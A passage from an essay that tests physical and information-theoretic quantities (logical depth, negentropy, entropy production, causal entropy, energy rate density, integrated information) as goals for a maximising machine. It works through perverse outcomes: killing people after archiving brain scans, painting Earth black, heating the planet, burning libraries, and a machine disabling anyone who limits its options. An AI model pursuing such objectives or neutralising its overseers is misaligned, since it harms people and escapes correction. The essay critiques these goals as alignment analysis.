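The difference fails by this more modest standard too. Benthall estimated that knowing a deep string can save at most about the time needed to compute it, so D(*u*) − D(*u*/*h*) cannot be much greater than D(*h*). A universe that contained only a stored copy of *h* would already reach this limit, because its depth is D(*h*) and a computer given *h* needs only the time to copy it. One commenter had asked why the machine could not scan everybody's brain, lock the data in a secure building and kill all the people. Benthall compared such storage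 to freezing patients until a cure exists and said it would still count as maintaining human existence. But the objective gives the machine no reason to revive anyone, since nothing that living people did afterwards could raise the score much further. Benthall had also suggested updating *h* as history goes on, but once only the archive was left, there would be no new human history to add.

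## Negentropy and entropy production

Logical depth and the measures before it apply to descriptions of objects. Supporters of an older tradition look for value in usable energy instead. Some want to save it, while others want to use it up.

In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that an organism stays alive by feeding on "negative entropy". An animal eats food with low entropy and gives off heat and waste with more. Léon Brillouin, another physicist, shortened the phrase to "negentropy". A system's negentropy is the amount by which its entropy *S* falls short of the most it could have:

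N = *S*ₘₐₓ − *S*.

Negentropy measures how much usable energy is left. If a system and its surroundings at temperature *T* can together still gain *N* units of entropy, the most work anyone can get from them is *T* × *N*.

Entropy production is the rate at which a process creates entropy. When heat flows at a rate *F* from a hot place to a cold one, this rate is

σ = *F* (1/*T*_cold − 1/*T*_hot).

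A 1,000-watt heater that glows at 1,000 kelvin in a room at 300 kelvin therefore produces about 2.3 watts per kelvin.

In an isolated system with a fixed *S*ₘₐₓ, each unit of entropy produced is a unit of negentropy lost. An agent that maximizes negentropy would therefore try to prevent the same processes that an agent maximizing entropy production would try to speed up as much as possible. The second agent can change only the speed, because the total entropy produced by the time the system reaches equilibrium equals its initial negentropy, whatever happens in between. The expansion of the universe complicates this calculation because it may raise *S*ₘₐₓ.

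### What the moral proposals ask for

Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909, published the essay collection *The Energetic Imperative* in 1912. Environment & Society Portal's *Friedrich Wilhelm Ostwald receives Nobel Prize* gives his rule as "Do not squander energy—utilize it!" Ostwald compared wasting energy to the sin against the Holy Ghost, because both are irreparable. He thought all culture aims to limit nature's dissipation of energy so that people can use the energy for their own purposes.

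Ostwald's rule requires efficiency but specifies no maximand. It also doesn't specify what people should use energy for, so it can support opposite policies. According to the encyclopedia article *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he opposed war before 1914 because it wasted energy. During the First World War he defended German nationalism, arguing that the German state was the best organized and wasted the least.

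The American physicist Robert Bruce Lindsay proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" in 1959 and restated it in a talk in 1970. In *The Larger Cybernetics*, he urges people to "consume" as much entropy as possible, meaning to increase the order around them. A refrigerator consumes entropy in this sense, although the whole process, including generating its electricity, produces more entropy than the refrigerator removes. Lindsay expects the effort to fail eventually because of the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls, but he sees this as a challenge to keep fighting.

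He calls for low entropy, and only locally. The phrase "as much as possible" makes his rule sound like a maximand, but by order he means civilization and rational thought, including philosophy and religion. He mentions the criticism that order is hard to define precisely and avoids it by stating the second law without the word, but his imperative still depends on the concept.

In *Xenology*, Robert Freitas (1979) looks for rules that humans and extraterrestrials could share, and proposes that all living beings should minimize the total entropy of the universe or maximize its total negentropy. In his view, beings with more negentropy have greater rights and deeper responsibilities. Three duties follow, in order of priority: avoid destroying, preserve what exists, and create. Maximizing the total can still require large sacrifices. Under his Rule of Submission, a civilization should willingly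 submit to the acts of a more negentropic one if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. Another rule permits a civilization to commit suicide if the universe gains more negentropy than the civilization loses.

In his information ethics, Luciano Floridi also says that people should prevent entropy, but he uses the word for the destruction or corruption of informational objects, not for the thermodynamic quantity. He does not combine the duties he proposes into a single total. In *The value added of organized information* (2015), Claudio Gnoli points out that if information has value in itself, everything has some intrinsic value, since everything contains information. He would refine the view with Bennett's logical depth, which would give the highest value to things like personal memories and collective knowledge.

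Effective accelerationism leans towards high throughput, meaning that a civilization should take in and use more and more energy. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, and a co-founder known as Bayeslord set out the movement's physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They write that the universe favours matter that captures free energy and turns it into entropy, but also that the movement aims for civilizations to turn free energy into "utility". These are different goals, since burning an oil well produces plenty of entropy and no utility. The founders want to accelerate growth while keeping markets and experiments diverse, and they doubt that anyone can steer a civilization towards a chosen objective. They do not say which quantity, if any, people should maximize.

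### A universe of cold fuel

Freitas's goal is the easiest to test, because he states it exactly. Nobody can reduce the total entropy of an isolated universe, so an agent can at best stop it from rising. Stars turn their fuel into starlight whether or not anybody uses the light, so the agent would put them out if it could. It would keep the hydrogen cold and spread too thinly to collapse into new stars. It would also have to do without life, which survives by dissipating free energy. The best reachable world is therefore a store of fuel that nobody ever uses. Freitas wanted life to fill the universe with complexity, so the maximum is degenerate by his own standard.

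The agent also chooses badly in smaller cases. Bennett's sterile bottle of nutrient would lose free energy if bacteria grew in it, so the agent would keep it sterile. Organized information hardly affects the score. Burning one gram of petrol at room temperature produces about 150 joules per kelvin of entropy, or roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits, while the disks that hold a library of a million books store about 4 × 10¹² bits. The agent would therefore accept the loss of trillions of such libraries to save a gram of petrol.

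Freitas describes more negentropic beings as those that possess more information or process it better, so he could object that he was thinking of information and complexity, not petrol. Thermodynamics would then no longer supply the measure, and he would need a measure of information or complexity, with the problems those measures have.

In Bennett's comparison of a human body with a vat of nitroglycerine, which one has more free energy can depend on whether the surrounding air is counted. Nitroglycerine contains its own oxygen and releases about 6 megajoules per kilogram when it explodes. Human fat releases about 39 megajoules per kilogram, but only if it can burn in air. If the air is counted, a person with 15 kilograms of fat has more free energy than 90 kilograms of nitroglycerine, and a heavier person usually has more than a lighter one. If the air isn't counted, even a much smaller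 vat has more than the person.

The definition also has to specify which processes can raise the entropy. If nuclear fusion counts, hydrogen dominates the score and a barrel of water outranks a human body. If gravitational collapse counts, *S*ₘₐₓ is higher still, because black holes have enormous entropy. Physicists choose which processes to include based on the problem they are solving. A theory of value would need a single fixed choice, and thermodynamics provides no basis for deciding which choice is morally right.

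An essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation raises a related objection. Its author sympathizes with effective accelerationism but points out that free energy is useful only relative to an observer who can use it. The author asks what the point would be of AI systems rearranging all the atoms of the solar system into one intricate crystal, even though this would be an extremely unlikely, low-entropy state.

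### A black planet

Living things score higher on entropy production to some extent, because a growing bacterial culture produces more entropy than a sterile bottle. But nitroglycerine scores higher than people on this measure too. When a kilogram explodes, it releases about as much heat in a fraction of a millisecond as a resting person gives off in 17 hours.

The same problem appears on the scale of a planet. Earth absorbs sunlight emitted at nearly 5,800 kelvin and radiates the energy back into space at about 255 kelvin. Gibbins and Haigh (2020), in *Entropy production rates of the climate*, use three models to estimate that this produces entropy at a rate of 1.28 to 1.31 watts per kelvin per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin for the whole planet. Turning sunlight into heat accounts for more than 60% of the total.

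Now replace Earth with a perfectly black, lifeless ball of the same size in the same orbit. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, but the ball absorbs all of it, an average of 343 watts per square metre. To give off this much heat, its surface must be at about 279 kelvin. Radiation carries 4/3 as much entropy as the same energy and temperature would give for heat, so the ball produces

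4/3 × 343 × (1/279 − 1/5,780) ≈ 1.56

watts per kelvin per square metre, or about 8.0 × 10¹⁴ for the whole ball. This is 21% more than Earth produces. If one leaves out the entropy that Earth produces by scattering sunlight back into space, the difference is 30%.

An agent that maximizes entropy production would therefore paint the planet black, covering the ice and forests, and get rid of the clouds. With enough material, it could surround the Sun with a cloud of black dust to catch the light that now misses the planets. Dust far from the Sun is colder, and a given amount of sunlight produces more entropy when a colder surface gives off the heat.

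A defender might reply that the planetary rate counts the wrong processes, because it includes everything that happens to sunlight, while Earth is interesting for its weather, water and life. Gibbins and Haigh also calculate two narrower rates. The table gives results from one of their models and the effects of two changes that each warm the surface by 5.5 degrees.

| Rate | What it includes | Earth, in milliwatts per kelvin per square metre | Stronger greenhouse effect | Less reflected sunlight |
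|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | all processes, including the absorption of sunlight | 1,286 | no change | +4% |
| Transfer | movement of heat within the climate, by matter or radiation | 76 | +18% | +6% |
| Material | movement of heat by matter only, for example in wind and rain | 27 | +29% | +6% |

The material rate avoids the problem of the black ball, which without air would have no wind or rain and so would score close to zero. But the water cycle contributes most of the material rate on Earth, and strengthening the greenhouse effect raises the rate quickly in this simple model. The agent would therefore have a reason to heat the planet to increase evaporation and rain, whatever happened to the people living there.

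Kleidon (2023), in *Working at the limit*, explains why entropy production is a poor way to distinguish an active system from a passive one. Suppose that 100 watts of heat flow steadily from a surface at 300 kelvin to air at 250 kelvin. If the heat simply spreads, the entropy production is 100 × (1/250 − 1/300), or 0.067 watts per kelvin. If a perfect heat engine is placed in between, it turns a sixth of the heat, 16.7 watts, into motion, which friction turns back into heat at 250 kelvin. The entropy production is then 16.7/250, which is also 0.067 watts per kelvin. In a steady state, entropy production depends only on the heat flow and the temperatures at the boundary.

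Kleidon prefers to study how much free energy, such as the engine's motion, a system generates. This measure would distinguish the engine from the bare surface, and living plants from rocks. As a maximand, though, it would favour covering the land with solar panels and connecting them to motors that only turn against friction. Kleidon notes that solar cells can get much more work out of sunlight than a heat engine that first turns the light into heat.

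### Following the will of the universe

The founders of effective accelerationism argue that thermodynamics already favours growing, intelligent civilizations, and that people should help this tendency along. They do not argue that black planets are good. Their physics comes from Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which builds on a result by Gavin Crooks. According to that result, a process that releases entropy Δ*S* into its surroundings is *e* to the power Δ*S*/*k* times as likely as the same process in reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant.

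England used this result to compare two possible outcomes of the same starting state. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds four factors in his formula that make an outcome more likely: the outcome is close to thermal equilibrium, the process leading to it could easily run backwards, that process dissipates a lot of energy on average, and it does so consistently. The argument for accelerationism relies on average dissipation, but the other factors can outweigh it.

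The essay's example is a tree sealed off from its surroundings except for light and heat. Nearly all the sunlight eventually becomes heat with or without the tree, so dissipation hardly favours the tree. The bare soil is closer to equilibrium, and in time the tree will die and rot. Similarly, Mercury receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth but has no life. England's formula also assumes that something outside the system drives it, as sunlight drives Earth. As far as anyone knows, nothing drives the universe from outside, so the formula can't be used to predict what will happen to the universe as a whole.

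Some climate scientists make the bolder claim that systems like the atmosphere settle into the state that produces the most entropy. Garth Paltridge came across the idea in the 1970s while searching for any quantity whose maximum or minimum would give realistic heat flows between the equator and the poles. The idea has worked best for heat transport in the atmosphere, but Kleidon reports that critics have attacked the theory behind it and its neglect of the planet's rotation. Even if the idea holds there, it applies to the material rate of entropy production, not the total. A planet that maximized the total would not have clouds and ice that reflect sunlight.

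Even if the universe does favour energy-hungry civilizations, no duty follows from that alone. The LessWrong essay compares the supposed tendency to infant death, which was also natural and which people were right to resist. It adds that somebody who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose to slow technological growth, as the founders fear they will, then the tendency is not like gravity, and they need a reason to follow it.

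Lindsay and the accelerationists both start from the second law of thermodynamics, but he tells people to fight the rise of entropy and they tell people to work with the universe's tendencies. Physics can't settle their disagreement, because they accept the same physics and differ in what they admire. The essay from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that even if thermodynamics does limit which futures are possible, many futures may remain within those limits, some of them much friendlier to people than others.

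### Keeping futures open

Tegmark considered Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer's causal entropy as a possible goal for a machine. It is the Shannon entropy of the paths that a system could take from its present state over some period τ. If there are eight equally likely paths, the entropy is 3 bits, and if there is only one possible path, it is zero. Causal entropy therefore measures neither a stock of usable energy nor the rate of using it up. A particle near the middle of a box has more room to move than one in a corner, so an agent that maximized causal entropy would push the particle towards the middle.

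As a guide to action, this is more sensible than hoarding or burning everything. It gives an agent reasons to keep some fuel in reserve and to avoid irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a useful species. It also explains why money and education are worth having before one knows what to do with them.

The definition doesn't specify how long τ is or how finely to distinguish paths, and both affect the ranking. If every molecule's movements count, a warm gas has far more possible paths than a city has possible decisions, and the measure favours random motion just as ordinary entropy does. The natural fix is to count only the options of people or other agents, but then somebody has to decide whose options count. A machine that maximized its own options would have a reason to disable anyone who might limit them.

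Even when it counts everybody's options, the measure gives the same weight to paths people want and paths they dread. A society in which anything might happen to its members tomorrow scores higher than one in which they can be fairly sure of a good day. The measure also penalizes commitment. Someone who could take any of eight jobs loses 3 bits by settling on one for good, even if it is the job they always wanted. Options are valuable mainly because they let people choose something, and the score doesn't include the value of what they choose.

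### Energy use as a mark of civilization

Supporters of effective accelerationism can answer that nobody wants entropy for its own sake. On this view, high energy use is a sign that a civilization is doing well, because hospitals, laboratories and spacecraft all need power. The essay from the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that most of the movement's followers are simply technology optimists who expect AI to serve humanity. This position is reasonable and avoids the problem of the black planet, because nobody would count painting a planet black as building a civilization.

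Treating energy use as only a sign of progress means giving it up as the maximand. An LED lamp gives as much light as a filament bulb with about a sixth of the electricity. If energy use has final value, switching to LEDs is a loss unless people use the saved electricity for something else. If energy use is only a sign of progress, the switch is an improvement, as nearly everyone thinks. Ostwald would have approved too, since the lamp wastes less energy.

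Judging by their own notes, the founders seem to care about something besides throughput. They write that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without being conscious, because such systems would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this prediction. If only energy use mattered, it would make no difference whether the prediction was true, since a zombie civilization that captured more energy than a conscious one would be better.

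## Energy rate density

A star releases far more energy than a flower, so total energy use is a poor measure of complexity. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson tries to correct this by dividing by mass. His energy rate density, written Φₘ, is the energy that passes through a system each second for each gram of the system:

Φₘ = power / mass.

The unit of energy rate density is the erg per second per gram. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so 10,000 of these units equal one watt per kilogram. Unlike entropy production, energy rate density does not depend on the temperatures at which energy enters and leaves.

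Chaisson published average energy rate densities for galaxies, stars, plants, animals and societies in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2011). He added birds, brains and machines in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (2011).

| System | Energy rate density, in ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants, on average | 900 |
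| Human body | 20,000 |
| Animals, on average | 40,000 |
| Birds | 90,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Laptop computer | 280,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Car | 1,000,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 |

Kinds of systems that appeared later in the history of the universe generally have higher energy rate densities. Chaisson concludes that complexity has risen over about 14 billion years and that energy flows helped drive the rise.

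### Description or value

Chaisson offers the measure as a description of cosmic history. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he calls it "an objective metric suitable to gauge relative degrees of complexity". He says that complex systems evolve "uncaringly" and that there is no evidence that humans are the high point of the story. When he says technology has improved human life, he judges by health, education and welfare, and adds that the improvement has come at the expense of a greatly increased demand for energy.

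Some of Chaisson's later work comes closer to giving advice. *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (2022) applies the measure to countries and cities and connects their energy budgets with how well society is doing. But it treats energy as something that helps a society do well, not as what doing well consists in. The problems below therefore all count against turning his description into a maximand, but only some of them count against the description itself.

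### Three calculations

The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram, or only a fifth of a milliwatt per kilogram.

A resting adult uses about 81 watts. The brain, which has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms, uses up to a quarter of this, or 20 watts. That is 14.3 watts per kilogram, or 1.4 × 10⁵ ergs per second per gram, close to Chaisson's figure.

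A processor that draws 100 watts on a chip of one gram scores 10⁹, about 7,000 times as much as the brain.

The results depend heavily on which energy and mass are counted. For human society, Chaisson divides the 18 trillion watts that people use by the mass of their bodies, leaving out everything they have built. If each person's share of buildings, roads and machines weighs 100 tonnes, including it lowers society's score from 500,000 to about 260, below that of the average plant. Chaisson leaves it out because he thinks the flow of energy through people as a group is what matters. But most of this energy flows through engines, furnaces and power stations, and he does count the machine's own mass for a car or an aircraft. His figure for the Boeing 747 is also hard to reproduce. The 110 megawatts and 180 tonnes he gives yield about 6 million, less than a quarter of the published value.

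### Birds, bicycles and bacteria

Chaisson accepts that a person scores 10,000 times as high as the Sun, because he thinks any living thing is more complex than a star. He also accepts that galaxies rank below most stars. He once wrote that our galaxy was as complex as a tropical forest, but now regards that as a subjective impression.

Birds have more than four times the energy rate density of humans. Chaisson suggests that some published figures for birds may describe active animals instead of resting ones, but also that birds may really be more complex than people, because they move in three dimensions and have intricate lungs and wings. He gives the same explanation for aircraft, which use computers and also fly.

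Chaisson also applies energy rate density to human activities. Fishing scores about 30,000, playing the violin 50,000, cutting down a tree 80,000 and riding a bicycle 200,000. He attributes the cyclist's high score partly to the difficulty of balancing. In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, Solis (2023) gives the much more plausible explanation that cycling uses the large muscles of the legs.

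Solis's broader complaint is that Chaisson takes a high score as evidence that birds, jets and cyclists are complex without checking this against any other measure. Some of the values that Solis quotes from Chaisson's 2001 book, *Cosmic Evolution*, are very hard to interpret as signs of complexity. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can reach 10⁶ and a common soil bacterium 10⁷, compared with 900 for the average plant. Chaisson argues that the soil bacterium's average is lower because it spends lean periods as a nearly inactive spore, but Solis points out that *E. coli* does not form spores. An actively growing *E. coli* culture would therefore score about 50 times as high as a person.

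The same book gives a Pentium II chip a score of 10¹¹ and says such chips are more complex, though not more sentient, than human brains because they calculate much faster. Chaisson has since withdrawn his values for single chips, arguing that "chips do nothing by themselves". This restriction is sensible, but brains do nothing by themselves either, and he still scores them separately from bodies. Even if only whole devices count, some simple machines score higher than brains. An old 60-watt light bulb weighs about 30 grams, so it scores 2 × 10⁷, more than a hundred times as much as a brain.

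Solis also notes that the book's figures include all the energy that flows through a system, even the energy it wastes. A more efficient machine can therefore look less complex than a wasteful one that does the same job.

### Flames, sparks and explosions

Energy rate density counts only energy that is flowing, so an undisturbed vat of nitroglycerine scores about zero. This places it well below a human being, as Bennett thought any measure of complexity should. But if the vat explodes, each kilogram releases its 6 megajoules in less than a millisecond, which gives a score above 6 × 10¹³, at least 3 billion times that of the human body.

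Much gentler fires also score very high. A candle burning about 6 grams of wax an hour releases about 70 watts. The hot gas in the flame weighs roughly half a milligram, so the flame scores about 10¹², millions of times as much as a brain. A spark that releases a thousandth of a joule in a millionth of a second has a power of 1,000 watts. The air it passes through may weigh a hundredth of a microgram, which would give it a score of about 10¹⁸.

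An agent can also raise a score by reducing the mass. A 100-gram candle scores about 7 million, and when it has burned down to 10 grams it scores ten times as much, although the flame is no bigger. Similarly, Chaisson's estimate for the Milky Way falls from 0.3 to 0.1 or less when he includes its dark matter, which has a great deal of mass but gives off hardly any light. A maximizer would therefore have a reason to remove anything that has mass but little energy flow. A brain scores about seven times as high as the body around it, so the agent would prefer to discard the body if it could feed the brain in some lighter way. A library would be an even easier target, because no energy flows through its books and burning them would both release energy and remove mass.

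Since the measure is a ratio, the agent also needs a rule for scoring a world that contains many systems. If only the highest ratio counts, a single spark can set the score, and the rest of the world makes no difference. If the agent averages over all the matter in its civilization, it has a reason to get rid of books, which add mass but use no energy. If it multiplies each system's score by its mass and adds up the results, the mass cancels out and leaves total power, which Chaisson rejected because a star would score higher than a flower. Adding up the scores over time removes the incentive to burn fuel quickly, because doubling the rate halves the time the fuel lasts, but the agent still has an incentive to shed mass.

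Maximizing energy rate density would favor worlds of flames and sparks. Chaisson would not want these worlds, because flames and sparks have very little of the "intricacy, complication, variety" by which he defines complexity.

### Paintings, processors and simulated worlds

Vidal and Delahaye considered energy rate density before they chose logical depth for their ethics. They mainly object that it ignores information and computation. No energy flows through a painting or a sculpture, so it has zero complexity on this measure and would have zero value if complexity determined value. Chaisson could answer that he only meant to measure open systems that need a flow of energy to persist. That is a good defence of the measure as a description, but a theory of value still has to cover paintings. If they have no score, the theory gives no reason to save one from a fire, except for its effects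 on things that do have a score.

One might credit the painting with the energy that went into making it. The ecologist Howard Odum's "emergy" does this by measuring the solar energy needed, directly or indirectly, to produce a thing. Vidal and Delahaye reply that an ingot of aluminium takes a lot of energy to make but is not particularly complex.

Another objection is that the amount of computation done per unit of energy varies. Vidal and Delahaye cite a 2011 finding that this ratio had doubled about every year and a half since the 1960s. At that rate, it increases a millionfold in thirty years. Delahaye and Vidal (2016) add in *Organized Complexity* that the ratio also varies between devices of the same period, since a CD player computes much less per unit of energy than a laptop.

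Chaisson's own figures support them. He points out that energy rate density rose because computers shrank, even as the power needed for each transistor fell. ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, scores 64,000, and a laptop of about 2010 scores 280,000. The score grew only about fourfold, while the speed of calculation grew more than a millionfold. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, scores 320,000, slightly more than the laptop, which Chaisson says could virtually match the early supercomputers.

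Vidal and Delahaye also point to Conway's Game of Life, in which complexity can grow although energy plays no part in the rules. The computer running the game uses electricity, but its energy rate density would hardly reflect the complexity of the simulated world, because a program that updates every cell at every step needs much the same power whether the grid contains intricate moving patterns or random flicker.

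### Comparing like with like

Some of the odd rankings come from unfair comparisons. Chaisson warns against comparing an animal at rest with another in flight, and describes his claims as broad trends with exceptions. A defender could go further and compare scores only within a class, such as mammals or aircraft. This works well for American fighter jets, whose scores rose with each of five generations, from 26 million to 82 million.

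Energy rate density works badly for mammals. Chaisson reports that their resting energy use per gram falls roughly with the fifth root of body mass, so a 20-gram mouse scores about eleven times as high as a 4-tonne elephant. He explains that small animals eat often, have a fast pulse and die young, but none of this makes a mouse more complex. He puts average power use per person at about 0.5 kilowatts in Africa, 4.5 in Europe and 12 in North America. Some of these differences reflect poverty, which is bad for other reasons, but few people would conclude that North American society is more than twice as complex as European society, let alone more than twice as good.

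Allowing comparisons only within a class also defeats the purpose of a maximand. An agent deciding whether to replace a forest with a data centre needs to compare plants with computers. Chaisson himself regards the ability to plot galaxies, animals and machines on a single graph as the measure's great advantage.

### The right amount of energy

Chaisson's better answer to the explosions is that every kind of system has an optimal range of energy flow: "too little or too much and systems abort". Plants need light and warmth but die if they get too much of either. In a star with ten times the Sun's mass, energy rate density climbs from 600 to 4,000 as the star fuses heavier elements. Eventually the flow exceeds the optimum and the star explodes as a supernova.

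Somebody who still wanted to maximize could aim for the highest score that doesn't destroy the system. *Dissipative systems have a maximum energy rate density of 10⁵ W/kg* (2024) proposes a general limit of this kind, based on data for systems from molecular engines to the observable universe. The limit equals 10⁹ ergs per second per gram, the same score as the one-gram processor, and separates stable systems from explosive ones such as atomic weapons and supernovae. The paper suggests it may also mark a maximum of complexity.

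However, stability does not guarantee complexity. A heater with the same power and mass as the processor has the same score, whatever the processor calculates. The limit may not even hold for simple parts. The wire in a 60-watt bulb weighs about 20 milligrams, so it dissipates 3 million watts per kilogram, thirty times the limit, yet it lasts about 1,000 hours.

Chaisson does not recommend pushing systems to their limits. He contrasts his view with that of Alfred Lotka, who speculated almost a century earlier that evolution maximizes the total flow of energy through living systems. According to Chaisson, the data show "no extremum principles of any kind".

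This avoids the flames and sparks, but it also gives up maximizing. If a plant does best within a certain range, more energy is better only up to a point set by the plant's needs. Energy then matters for keeping the plant alive, as water does, and a gardener who wants a healthy plant has no reason to use as much water as possible. The ranges also don't help to choose between a forest and a star when both are within their own limits.

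## Integrated information

Energy rate density peaks in sparks, and most of the measures discussed before it peak in noise, counters or cold fuel, so a world that maximizes one of them need not contain anybody. Integrated information looks like an exception, because the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004 as a measure of consciousness. He writes it as Φ (phi), which is unrelated to Chaisson's Φₘ. If Tononi's theory is right, a world with a high Φ contains at least one conscious being, so an agent that maximizes Φ can't end up with an empty universe.

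Integrated information theory starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as unity. Someone looking at a bedroom has one experience of the whole room, not separate experiences of its left and right halves. The theory then looks for physical systems with matching features. A system matches the unity of experience if cutting it into parts would change how it affects itself. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) sets out the current version of the theory.

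### Two units that copy each other

Take two units, A and B, that are each either on or off. At every step, each copies the other's last state, and at the moment both are on. The calculation begins by putting the system into each of its four possible states and recording what follows. It then compares the intact system with a damaged one, in which random signals replace some of the connections:

φ = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*).

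Here *p* is the probability of the next state, given the present one, in the intact system, and *q* is the same probability after the cut. The intact pair is certain to stay on, so *p* = 1. If random signals replace both connections, each unit has an even chance of being on, so *q* = 1/4 and φ = 2 ibits (intrinsic bits). Cutting only one connection gives 1 ibit.

The theory scores a system by its least damaging cut. To compare cuts of different sizes, it divides each result by the largest value the cut could have produced in any system. Both cuts then score 1. The theory breaks ties by using the larger undivided value, which gives the pair 2 ibits. The same calculation for the previous state also gives 2, and the system's score, φₛ, is the lower of the two results. If B copied A but A did not depend on B, cutting the connection from B to A would make no difference, and φₛ would be zero. Any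 system whose signals only travel forwards therefore scores zero.

Many overlapping groups of units may have a positive φₛ, but under the exclusion rule only the group with the highest score counts as conscious. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of the units together score 0.17, all three score 0.13, and one of the pair scores 0.06 alone. Only the pair therefore counts as conscious, and the third unit has no part in its experience.

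Finally, Φ for the winner is the sum of the contributions from its parts and from the relations among their causes and effects. A part contributes if it has a cause and an effect within the system that its own pieces can't account for. A relation exists when causes or effects involve the same unit in the same state. In the copying pair, A and B contribute 1 ibit each. The cause and effect of each also involve the same unit, and this relation adds another ibit for each, so Φ is 4.

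Relations can make Φ grow very quickly. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units, each copying the one before it, with a φₛ of 1.74 and a Φ of only 7.65. Six units in a more varied lattice have more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747. Roughly, φₛ determines which systems are conscious, and Φ measures how conscious they are.

The formula is still changing. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a fully deterministic system has no alternatives from its own point of view and so can't make a difference to itself. They therefore cap φₛ at log₂(1/*p*). For the perfect copiers, *p* is 1, so the score drops from 2 ibits to zero. If each unit copies correctly nine times in ten, *p* is 0.81 and the score drops from 1.37 ibits to 0.30. The pair now scores highest when its units copy correctly about 77% of the time.

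### Does a brain have a Φ?

Calculating Φ requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. In many systems, the next state also depends on earlier history that the present state, as researchers describe it, does not fully capture, and the theory doesn't specify which histories to assume. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, concluded that version 3.0 of the theory gives no definite Φ for physical systems in general. One could treat all possible histories as equally likely, but for some systems the result never converges as the calculation includes more of the past.

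Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find the same problem in version 4.0. That version requires finding the highest score over every way of dividing a system into units, such as neurons or molecules, and over every time scale. If even one of these descriptions has memory, the search has no answer, and common descriptions of brains do have memory. Voltages are also a problem because they vary continuously, while the formula needs a finite list of states.

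Φ is thus less well defined than Kolmogorov complexity, which has an exact value even where no algorithm can compute it. Under the current theory, a brain has no Φ. Barrett and his co-authors are agnostic about whether a revision can fix this problem.

Computing Φ is hard even where it is well defined. A system of six units can have up to 2⁶³ − 1 relations, about nine quintillion. Mathematical shortcuts can sum the relations without listing them, but the number of possible groups and cuts also grows very rapidly, so researchers can fully analyse only idealized systems of a few units and need a substitute for Φ in anything larger.

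*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) describes training a language model with a reward based on the "intrinsic information" of each piece of text it produces, a quantity chosen because Φ would take too long to compute. This quantity leaves out integration, the feature that gives the theory its name. It is also calculated by treating the model's output as the state of the system, whereas the theory applies to the physical machine. According to Albantakis and colleagues, ordinary computers would experience nothing, or nearly nothing, whatever program they ran. A higher reward therefore doesn't mean, by the theory's own standard, that anyone has become more conscious.

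### What the experiments can show

The most successful substitute, the perturbational complexity index, comes from medicine. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response on the scalp, and measure how varied it is. The index is reliably lower in people who are deeply asleep or under anaesthesia than in people who are awake. Doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

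Barrett and colleagues regard this as encouraging for the theory, but they insist that the index is a proxy for Φ, as a country's output is for its standard of living, and not an approximation. Φ has no value for a brain, so nobody can say how far the index is from it. The results also fit weaker versions of the theory and, arguably, rival theories.

The Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of integrated information theory and its main rival, global workspace theory, published a more direct test in *Nature* in 2025. The two sides agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 volunteers as they looked at images. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronized for as long as an image was visible. The activity did last as long as the image, but the researchers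 did not find the sustained synchronization. Global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared. This burst was generally missing.

These tests examined where and when activity occurs in human brains. They could provide evidence against the theory's account of the cortex, but they could not confirm the formula for Φ, let alone its results for systems unlike brains.

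In 2023, more than a hundred researchers, including the neuroscientist Steve Fleming, signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience* (2023), a blog post, reports that Fleming objected to how science journalists had presented the first results of the joint test. The two sides continued the argument in journals in 2025. One complaint is that the theory implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. Closer to Truth's *critiques of integrated information theory* answers that such criticism doesn't disqualify the theory, since the multiverse in cosmology draws similar criticism, but adds that the multiverse has more independent theoretical support.

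The dispute over the theory matters more for a maximand than for brain research. A neurologist can use the index without believing that Φ measures consciousness in every possible machine, but an agent that maximizes Φ acts on that belief.

### The conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on the coffee experiment, looked for machines with a high Φ. His *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* uses an earlier definition of Φ, which divides a system into two parts and measures how much information they pass to each other. It uses the division where this amount is lowest relative to the size of the parts.

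His machine holds *n* numbers, each between 0 and *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime. At each step, it replaces every number with a weighted sum of all of them. Aaronson chose weights that make every group of outputs depend as strongly as possible on every group of inputs. All cuts then tie, which leaves Φ undefined, so he weakened the machine slightly by repeating half of the sums. This left one least damaging cut and gave

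Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*,

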